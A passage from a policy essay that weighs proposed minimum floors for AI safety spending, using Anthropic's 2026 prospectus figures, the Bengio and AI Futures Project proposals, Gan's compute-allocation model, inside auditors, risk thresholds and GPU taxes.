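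Anthropic says it plans to bring in evaluators from several independent organisations, give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, and have them monitor figures like these. If it does, the evaluators could check the underlying records, as Equifax's assessor did. How useful their work is will depend largely on whether they can publish findings that Anthropic dislikes.

### Safety costs in Anthropic's prospectus

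Anthropic's prospectus for a planned share sale, published on 26 October 2026, reported $8.95 billion of compute and infrastructure costs for the first half of the year, including $2.38 billion for serving customers. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, in Tom's Hardware, estimated that free access to Claude, Anthropic's model, cost at most another $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use.

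Safety is not among the three main costs listed by Tom's Hardware, which are serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. Safety research presumably falls under research and development. Anthropic runs all its work on one shared pool of compute and doesn't explain how it divides it. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reported that the draft version didn't disclose how much Anthropic spends on safety research either.

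If safety took 6% of the $5.93 billion, it cost about $356 million over the half-year, a rough guess based on the July estimate. The same sum would be quite a different percentage of other totals.

| Denominator, first half of 2026 | Total | $356 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for training, research and internal use | $5.93 billion | 6.0% |
| All compute and infrastructure | $8.95 billion | 4.0% |
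| Revenue | $16.29 billion | 2.2% |

This estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. It extrapolates from one week in July to the previous six months, counts all internal use as research, though some of it surely isn't, and leaves out salaries. But the table shows why a promise of "5% for safety" would mean little until the developer said 5% of what. By this estimate, Anthropic already spends at least 5% on safety by one denominator, but less than 5% by the other two.

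A safety figure in the prospectus would have been more credible than one in a blog post, because investors can sue a company over a misleading prospectus. Anthropic probably left it out because shareholders may see a large safety budget as lost profit. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic told investors in the draft that the returns on its safety investments are unclear, and that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company was playing down how much it would really pay for safety to sound like a normal business.

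If he is right, a developer has reason to exaggerate its safety spending to the public and understate it to investors. A single audited figure given to both audiences would help with both problems.

The prospectus also disclosed, according to the Indian Express, that Anthropic had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. Such a delay can cost a company far more than $356 million if a rival releases a better model in the meantime, but it would not count towards a spending floor.

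OpenAI has confidentially filed for its own share sale, according to Tom's Hardware, though Altman has said it won't happen this year. When its prospectus becomes public, outsiders may be able to compare the two companies' compute costs. Google's and Meta's AI laboratories are part of much larger businesses, so their parent companies' accounts are less likely to show what the laboratories spend on particular items.

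### The principles and the accord

Developers have signed two joint statements since September 2026, and the reported terms of both do not mention spending. In December the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, published ten AI principles at Buckingham Palace. Representatives of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic were present, according to the Associated Press article *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*. The principles are called the Dumfries House Principles, after the Scottish house where the companies first met.

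The principles quoted in the press concern conduct and purpose. In the wording of LBC's *Tech giants agree guiding principles for AI after roundtable with King*, AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design", people must always stay in control of it, and its benefits and burdens "should be shared fairly". None of these principles includes a sum, a percentage or a date, so a company could sign them all without changing its budget. James Arroyo, the foundation's director, described them as a framework to guide choices, which is more modest than a pledge. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to reach a global agreement on AI by the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, where governments could ask for something more specific.

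The White House accord of September 2026 comes closer to a check. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, and press reports at the time described commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and not enforceable in court, and none of the reported commitments sets a minimum for safety spending. An auditor could still usefully examine a figure like Anthropic's 6% if a company asked it to, but the company would first have to produce the figure and say what it had counted.

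## Proposed floors for AI safety spending, tested against the record

AI developers have not agreed on a minimum for safety spending, but researchers have proposed several. The proposals range from a single demand in a scientific journal to a detailed plan for an American law.

### The proposals

In the best-known proposal, made in 2023 and published in *Science* in 2024, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. They specified the purpose of the spending, the minimum share and the budgets it applied to, but not a deadline or a way to check compliance. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, treats the proposal and OpenAI's disputed 20% pledge as forerunners of the current plans to slow AI development.

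The most detailed plan is *How to pace the US frontier*, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in August 2026. It proposes that the US government require every frontier developer to use at least 25% of its compute for safety research and at least 70% for serving outside customers, leaving at most 5% for capability research. The safety floor would start at about 5% and rise to about 25% once regulators had seen what the research produced.

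The group is confident that strict limits make sense once AI reaches a milestone it calls Automated Coder, when a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI. Its members' median forecasts range from 2027 to 2030. Until then, the group recommends a pilot with a safety floor of 5% to 20%. A separate suggestion from November 2026 would tie a 25% share to a capability score.

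| | Bengio and co-authors | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Safety and ethical use | Published safety research, or compute donated to safety nonprofits |
| Minimum | One third | About 5%, rising to about 25% |
| Denominator | AI research and development budget | All of the developer's compute |
| Trigger | None | A pilot now, strict limits from Automated Coder |
| Check | None | Publication, and auditors inside the company |

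Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has not proposed a share for safety spending. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks, but gave no number. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he set out five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing. For pacing, he prefers blocking models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching safety improvements to capping compute, but proposed no values for the thresholds, according to Diario TI's Spanish-language news report *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

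Amodei said Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). A compute floor would barely reflect this shift in staff, although the shift may do more for safety than a few extra percentage points of compute.

His speed limit also requires deciding what counts as safety research. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, but could use it for safety work immediately. A developer would therefore have the same reason to call its research "safety" as under a spending floor.

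### Publishing the research

The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work. It thinks a regulator would struggle to separate the two, partly because the company knows much more about the research than the regulator does.

The proposal would require the company to publish the results and code from any research it counts towards the floor. The company could still count capability research, but it would have to pay for the compute and share the findings with all its rivals.

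In an invented example, a unit of compute costs 1. It earns the company 1.5 if used for secret capability research, but only 0.3 if the company has to publish the findings and rivals copy them. Genuine safety research earns 0.4 by reducing the company's accidents, whether or not the findings are published. Without a publication rule, the company gains 0.5 by passing off capability research as safety research. With the rule, it loses 0.7 that way and 0.6 by doing genuine safety research, so it prefers the genuine work, and the regulator doesn't have to classify the research.

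This is a clever solution to relabelling, and nothing in the defence record resembles it. A developer that counts capability research as safety loses most of the advantage it hoped to gain, while a government can count a bridge as defence and still have the bridge.

The rule works less well when a finding helps only the company that made it, for instance because it depends on that company's own data. It also doesn't make a company care about the quality of its safety research. A developer that expects to lose money on the compute anyway could fill the quota with large, easy experiments that nobody needs, though outsiders could see that it had done so.

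Published capability research also helps the whole industry advance. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a floor of around 5%, low enough to be tolerable even if all the money went to capability research. Regulators would adjust the rules until the work seemed to produce safety progress without too much capability progress, and only then raise the floor.

The main drawback of requiring publication is that it can make safety research less useful. If a company has to publish all the code involved, it won't want to use its newest systems in safety experiments, because rivals would learn how they work. Its researchers might then study older systems that matter less. The AI Futures Project would let companies withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, and let researchers ask auditors for further exceptions. The auditors would have to recognise any capability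 progress and make sure it was still published. The exceptions would therefore bring back part of the problem that publication was meant to avoid.

Some safety results are also dangerous to publish. A team that tests whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon may produce instructions for building one. Such work would need an exception even if it revealed nothing about the company's technology.

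### Auditors with inside access

The AI Futures Project thinks another design could compete with its own. Companies could keep their safety research private, and outside auditors with access to internal systems would verify that the compute went to safety. The auditors would also estimate how much the company could gain by using any capability findings in its own models, and regulators would adjust the floor accordingly. This design would protect secrets and let researchers use the newest systems, but it relies on the auditors' judgement and on what they can see.

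OpenAI has started to let outside assessors in, signing agreements with four organisations on 16 November 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research, one of the four, will have six people working within OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can say how the redactions affect its conclusions.

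Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. That restriction would have mattered for the Superalignment pledge, because most of what the public knows about it came from employees. Under Apollo's terms, an assessor could still report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he explained that even a company with nothing else to hide has intellectual property to protect.

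The first OpenAI assessments cover the behaviour of models and the safeguards around them, not how the company divides its compute. An auditor could check total compute use from computer logs without learning many secrets. To judge whether an experiment was safety research, the auditor would have to examine its details, which a company has the most reason to restrict access to.

### Who gives up the compute

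A developer that must use more compute for safety has to take it from something else. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models this choice with a starting split of 45% of compute for serving customers, 50% for capability research and 5% for safety research. With that split, AI in the model takes 18 months to go from Automated Coder to outperforming top human experts at nearly all mental work.

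In the model, capability F advances at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F)(xK)^ε

where K is the developer's total compute and x is the share it uses for capability research. φ(F) represents how much faster research goes when the researchers have a better model. With ε at ½, as in Gan's scenario, halving the research share slows progress to about 71% of its previous speed.

In the model, some danger builds up every month that a capable system is in use, and some comes with each gain in capability, however slowly developers make it. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that reduces all later danger, so research done earlier reduces more of it.

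If the compute comes from customers' share, models improve on the original schedule, but customers get less service in the meantime. If it comes from capability research, safety knowledge has longer to build up before each new capability arrives, but people are exposed for longer to the monthly danger at each level of capability. Customers also wait longer for better models and for the compute that will become available when capability research is finished.

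Whether compute for safety should come from customers or capability research depends largely on how much compute customers can use after capability research ends. In Gan's baseline, taking it from customers does less harm if they would then receive more than 63.5% of all compute. Below that share, customers lose less by waiting, and capability research should contribute too.

Gan then lets a regulator move compute to safety, reducing the value customers receive over the 18 months by 11.5%. If value grows with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, a constant cut of that size would raise safety's share from 5% to roughly 15%. Gan's version does more of the safety work early, and the chance of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI, falls from 75% to 51%.

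The 75% is an assumption, so this is not a forecast. The AI Futures Project used the number in a worked example, only to illustrate its plan. Gan also tried a starting risk of 25%, which fell to 14%.

In both results, the extra safety research removes nearly half the accumulated hazard. A probability P corresponds to an accumulated hazard H through P = 1 − e^(−H), so the fall from 75% to 51% reduces H from 1.39 to 0.71, and the fall from 25% to 14% reduces it from 0.29 to 0.15. The same proportional reduction would lower a starting risk of 2% to about 1%. The model does not determine which starting risk is right, and the size of the reduction depends on assumptions about how productive safety research is.

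The AI Futures plan would preserve the compute that serves customers and take away nearly all the compute used for capability research. Cutting capability research from Gan's 50% of compute to 5% multiplies its pace by √(5/50), or about 0.32. Total compute doubles every six months in Gan's scenario, which offsets part of the cut, so the 18 months become about 33.

Safety research that also advances capability would undo some of this delay. The AI Futures Project assumes the effect would equal another five points of capability research. In Gan's equation, that raises the multiplier to about 0.45 and shortens the period from 33 months to about 28. This removes a third of the extra time, even though the developer has met both minimums honestly.

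### A 25% floor on Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's prospectus reported compute and infrastructure costs of $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026, of which an estimated $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use. A 25% floor would be about $2.2 billion on the full amount and about $1.5 billion on the smaller one. If safety research cost roughly $356 million, an estimate based on the July share, Anthropic would have to spend about six times as much to meet the first floor and four times as much to meet the second. Bengio's floor of one third would be about $2.0 billion on the smaller amount, and more if the research budget included salaries.

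The table below applies the whole AI Futures plan to the same half-year. It counts free users as customers and uses the highest estimate of what they cost.

| Use of compute | Estimated cost, first half of 2026 | Under the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | $3.02 billion (34%) | At least $6.27 billion (70%) |
| Safety research | $0.36 billion (4%) | At least $2.24 billion (25%) |
| Capability research and internal use | $5.57 billion (62%) | At most $0.45 billion (5%) |

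The plan would cut capability research and internal use by more than 90%. Most of the freed compute would go to customers, so the 70% minimum would change Anthropic's business more than the safety floor would. Anthropic would have to more than double the service it provides, perhaps by cutting prices. The AI Futures Project intends this, because its main aim is to slow capability research without depriving companies of revenue. A 25% safety floor alone would be much milder. On these figures, Anthropic could meet it and still spend nearly $3.7 billion on capability research and internal use.

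These accounts don't settle Gan's question about who should pay. Gan noted that, according to one developer's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. This exceeded the 64% research share at which capability research becomes the cheaper source, even if customers could use all the compute it released. The 73% matches Anthropic's figures, but it includes free users and safety research. Without them, about 62% is left, just below Gan's threshold. Some internal use probably isn't capability research either, so capability research's share may be lower still.

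### Definitions, baselines and checks

Bengio's purpose, "safety and ethical use", has the same weakness as NATO's wider 1.5% category. Most companies already do plenty of work that would fit it, from content moderation to legal advice. The AI Futures Project's publication rule is a better substitute for a written definition than anything NATO has. But it would also let companies donate compute to outside safety nonprofits, and a developer could favour a nonprofit whose research suited its products. Regulators would need an independence rule for these donations too.

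Total compute is a fairly good denominator because auditors can count chips. Companies could still misclassify how they use that compute. For example, a developer could report capability research as customer service by selling model access to an outside firm that uses it to produce training data, then buying the data back. The AI Futures Project would stop this by banning developers from buying AI-generated data and from training on customers' data.

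A company like Google raises a different problem, because its chips also run search and advertising. A quarter of all Google's compute would be an enormous safety budget. A quarter of its AI laboratory's compute would be more reasonable, but Google would have some freedom to decide which chips belonged to the laboratory. Canada used similar freedom when it counted its Coast Guard towards its defence spending target.

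Neither proposal requires a baseline, so a developer could count research it had already planned. T-Mobile's settlement required spending above the company's own budget. Regulators could improve on that by making developers report how they divide their compute for a year or two before regulators announce the level of the floor. Developers would have less reason to inflate the safety share during that period. As a start, Anthropic has estimated its own division for one week in July, though it said it would expect its figures to change if developers coordinated on pacing.

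A baseline would also show whether developers above the floor were cutting back, as the most generous Indian companies did after a legal minimum took effect. A 5% floor could lead a developer that already uses 8% of its compute for safety to use less, particularly if it had been using the higher figure to attract staff.

The AI Futures plan is much stronger than NATO's on verification, because the law would be enforceable and auditors would work inside the companies, as Equifax's assessor did. The group also thinks that interviews with employees and protection for whistleblowers might be enough if penalties were harsh. OpenAI's former employees could have lost shares for criticising the company, so whistleblower protection would have to cover shares as well as jobs.

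A voluntary floor would be much weaker. In the White House accord of September 2026, six companies said they "believe each company should implement" certain controls. *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, written for Homeland Security News Wire by a former official who negotiated security agreements with companies for the US government, explained that a government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should" because nobody can prove a breach of them. NATO's leaders used "aim to" in 2014 for much the same reason, that a breach could not be proved.

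Neither proposal has a good measure of results. The AI Futures Project would track how capable models become and use the scores to adjust the minimums, but a capability score doesn't show whether a model is safe. Publishing the work would help because outside researchers could judge it and try to repeat it. NATO keeps information about its members' forces secret, so outsiders can't assess them in the same way.

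### How AI developers differ from allies

NATO has 32 members, while only a handful of companies train the most capable models. This makes inside auditors more practical, since a few small teams could cover the whole industry. Having so few companies also makes the effect of a spending floor almost impossible to measure. Becker's comparison of four Nordic countries was already fragile, and a comparison of five or six companies under the same law would have no control group.

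Allies also have more reason than AI developers to be open with one another, since they may have to fight together. A developer gains nothing by telling a rival how its research works. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, reported that Anthropic's rate of progress had nearly doubled in a year, but Anthropic withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons, according to Diario TI.

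Competition makes voluntary spending harder for AI developers than for military allies. Germany is safer when Poland buys tanks, and it loses nothing. A developer that moves compute from capability research to safety may make everyone a little safer, but its competitors can take its customers. A legal floor for all American developers would remove much of this disadvantage at home.

The law would not bind Chinese developers. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months. It estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concluded that limits on American companies' compute or methods would erase a sizeable part of the lead but probably not all of it. Both estimates support a temporary domestic floor better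 than a permanent one. The publication rule still poses a difficulty, since Chinese companies could read the published research too.

Antitrust law limits what companies can agree among themselves. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the American law firm Holland & Knight, agreements between competitors to slow capability development could count as restrictions on output or innovation under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. Existing exemptions for joint research offer only partial protection. A joint promise to spend at least 5% on safety would look less like such a restriction than a joint 5% limit on capability research, though lawyers might still worry about competitors sharing budget information. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quoted Amodei as saying that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need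 government support.

AI budgets also grow much faster than GDP. If Anthropic's compute costs grew another 3.8-fold, a 25% floor would rise from $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026 to about $8.5 billion a year later. Safety teams could not expand that quickly without wasting money. Korean banks left nearly a third of their 2025 security budgets unspent, even though those budgets were growing far more slowly. Indian companies complained that they couldn't find suitable causes in time. A floor that rose in steps would suit AI developers better, as long as regulators published the steps in advance.

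### Risk thresholds and taxes

A developer can spend a quarter of its compute on safety and still release a dangerous model. Some researchers would therefore regulate the danger directly. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) described promises that "if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place", with the developer delaying the model if the protections aren't ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to stop ordinary users from easily getting that help.

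Unlike a spending floor, such a threshold doesn't penalize a developer for finding a cheap safeguard. It also gives credit for safety measures that use little compute, such as delaying a training run or withdrawing a model that misbehaves.

The AI Futures Project's August plan included a stricter version, in which outside assessors would estimate the risk each company posed and the law would cap it at, for instance, 1% a month. Three companies operating at that cap for 17 months would together create a risk of about 40%. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

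In August the group called this its best guess at the ideal system, but said it would be difficult to run. By December it thought this was the wrong time for such a system. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, preferred capping the compute used for AI research over the capability thresholds that Amodei had proposed. An auditor can count chips, but nobody can yet measure a 1% risk of catastrophe. In its August plan, the group also warned that companies would press the assessors to find their models safe.

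Voluntary thresholds have a poor record. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training a model that crossed certain thresholds unless it could be sure of safety. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one of its executives said unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recounts that Anthropic also concluded its thresholds had not produced agreement about how risky particular models were. A legal threshold would bind competitors too, but it would not produce that agreement.

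Thresholds also give developers little reason to do research that might pay off only in several years. A company that must keep its current risk low will spend on monitoring its current models. This is the best argument for a spending floor as well, with the money reserved for longer-term research. OpenAI's monitoring system, which uses a lot of compute but mostly guards existing models, suggests that a floor would need to treat monitoring and longer-term research separately.

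In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose that the government define the point at which AI that does its own research becomes severely risky. Developers who passed it would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to wider use of existing AI. The group isn't certain that the benefits of slowing development outweigh the drawbacks, so it favours policies that would do little harm if the danger proved small. Those might include a 5% pilot, but clearly not a 5% limit on capability research.

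A tax could raise money for safety research without requiring developers to do the research themselves. Gan mentioned that the economist Charles Jones has asked whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, should fund it. Tax officials would count chips, and whoever awarded the grants would decide what qualified as safety research. A 5% levy on Anthropic's compute costs for the first half of 2026 would have raised about $448 million, more than the company seems to have spent on safety compute.

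The researchers who received the money would still depend on developers for access to the newest models. A government might also spend the revenue on something else. Gan cited research by Guerreiro and co-authors showing that taxes fall short when developers disagree about how great the risk is. Presumably a developer that sees little danger would pay the tax and carry on as before.

Tax credits for companies that do their own safety research would avoid the access problem, but they would reward companies for relabelling other research as safety work. In South Korea, banks were preparing their claims for a discount on data-leak fines almost as soon as the higher fines took effect. An AI developer with billions of dollars of research that mixes safety with other aims would have far more to reclassify, and the tax office would have to decide which experiments were safety research.
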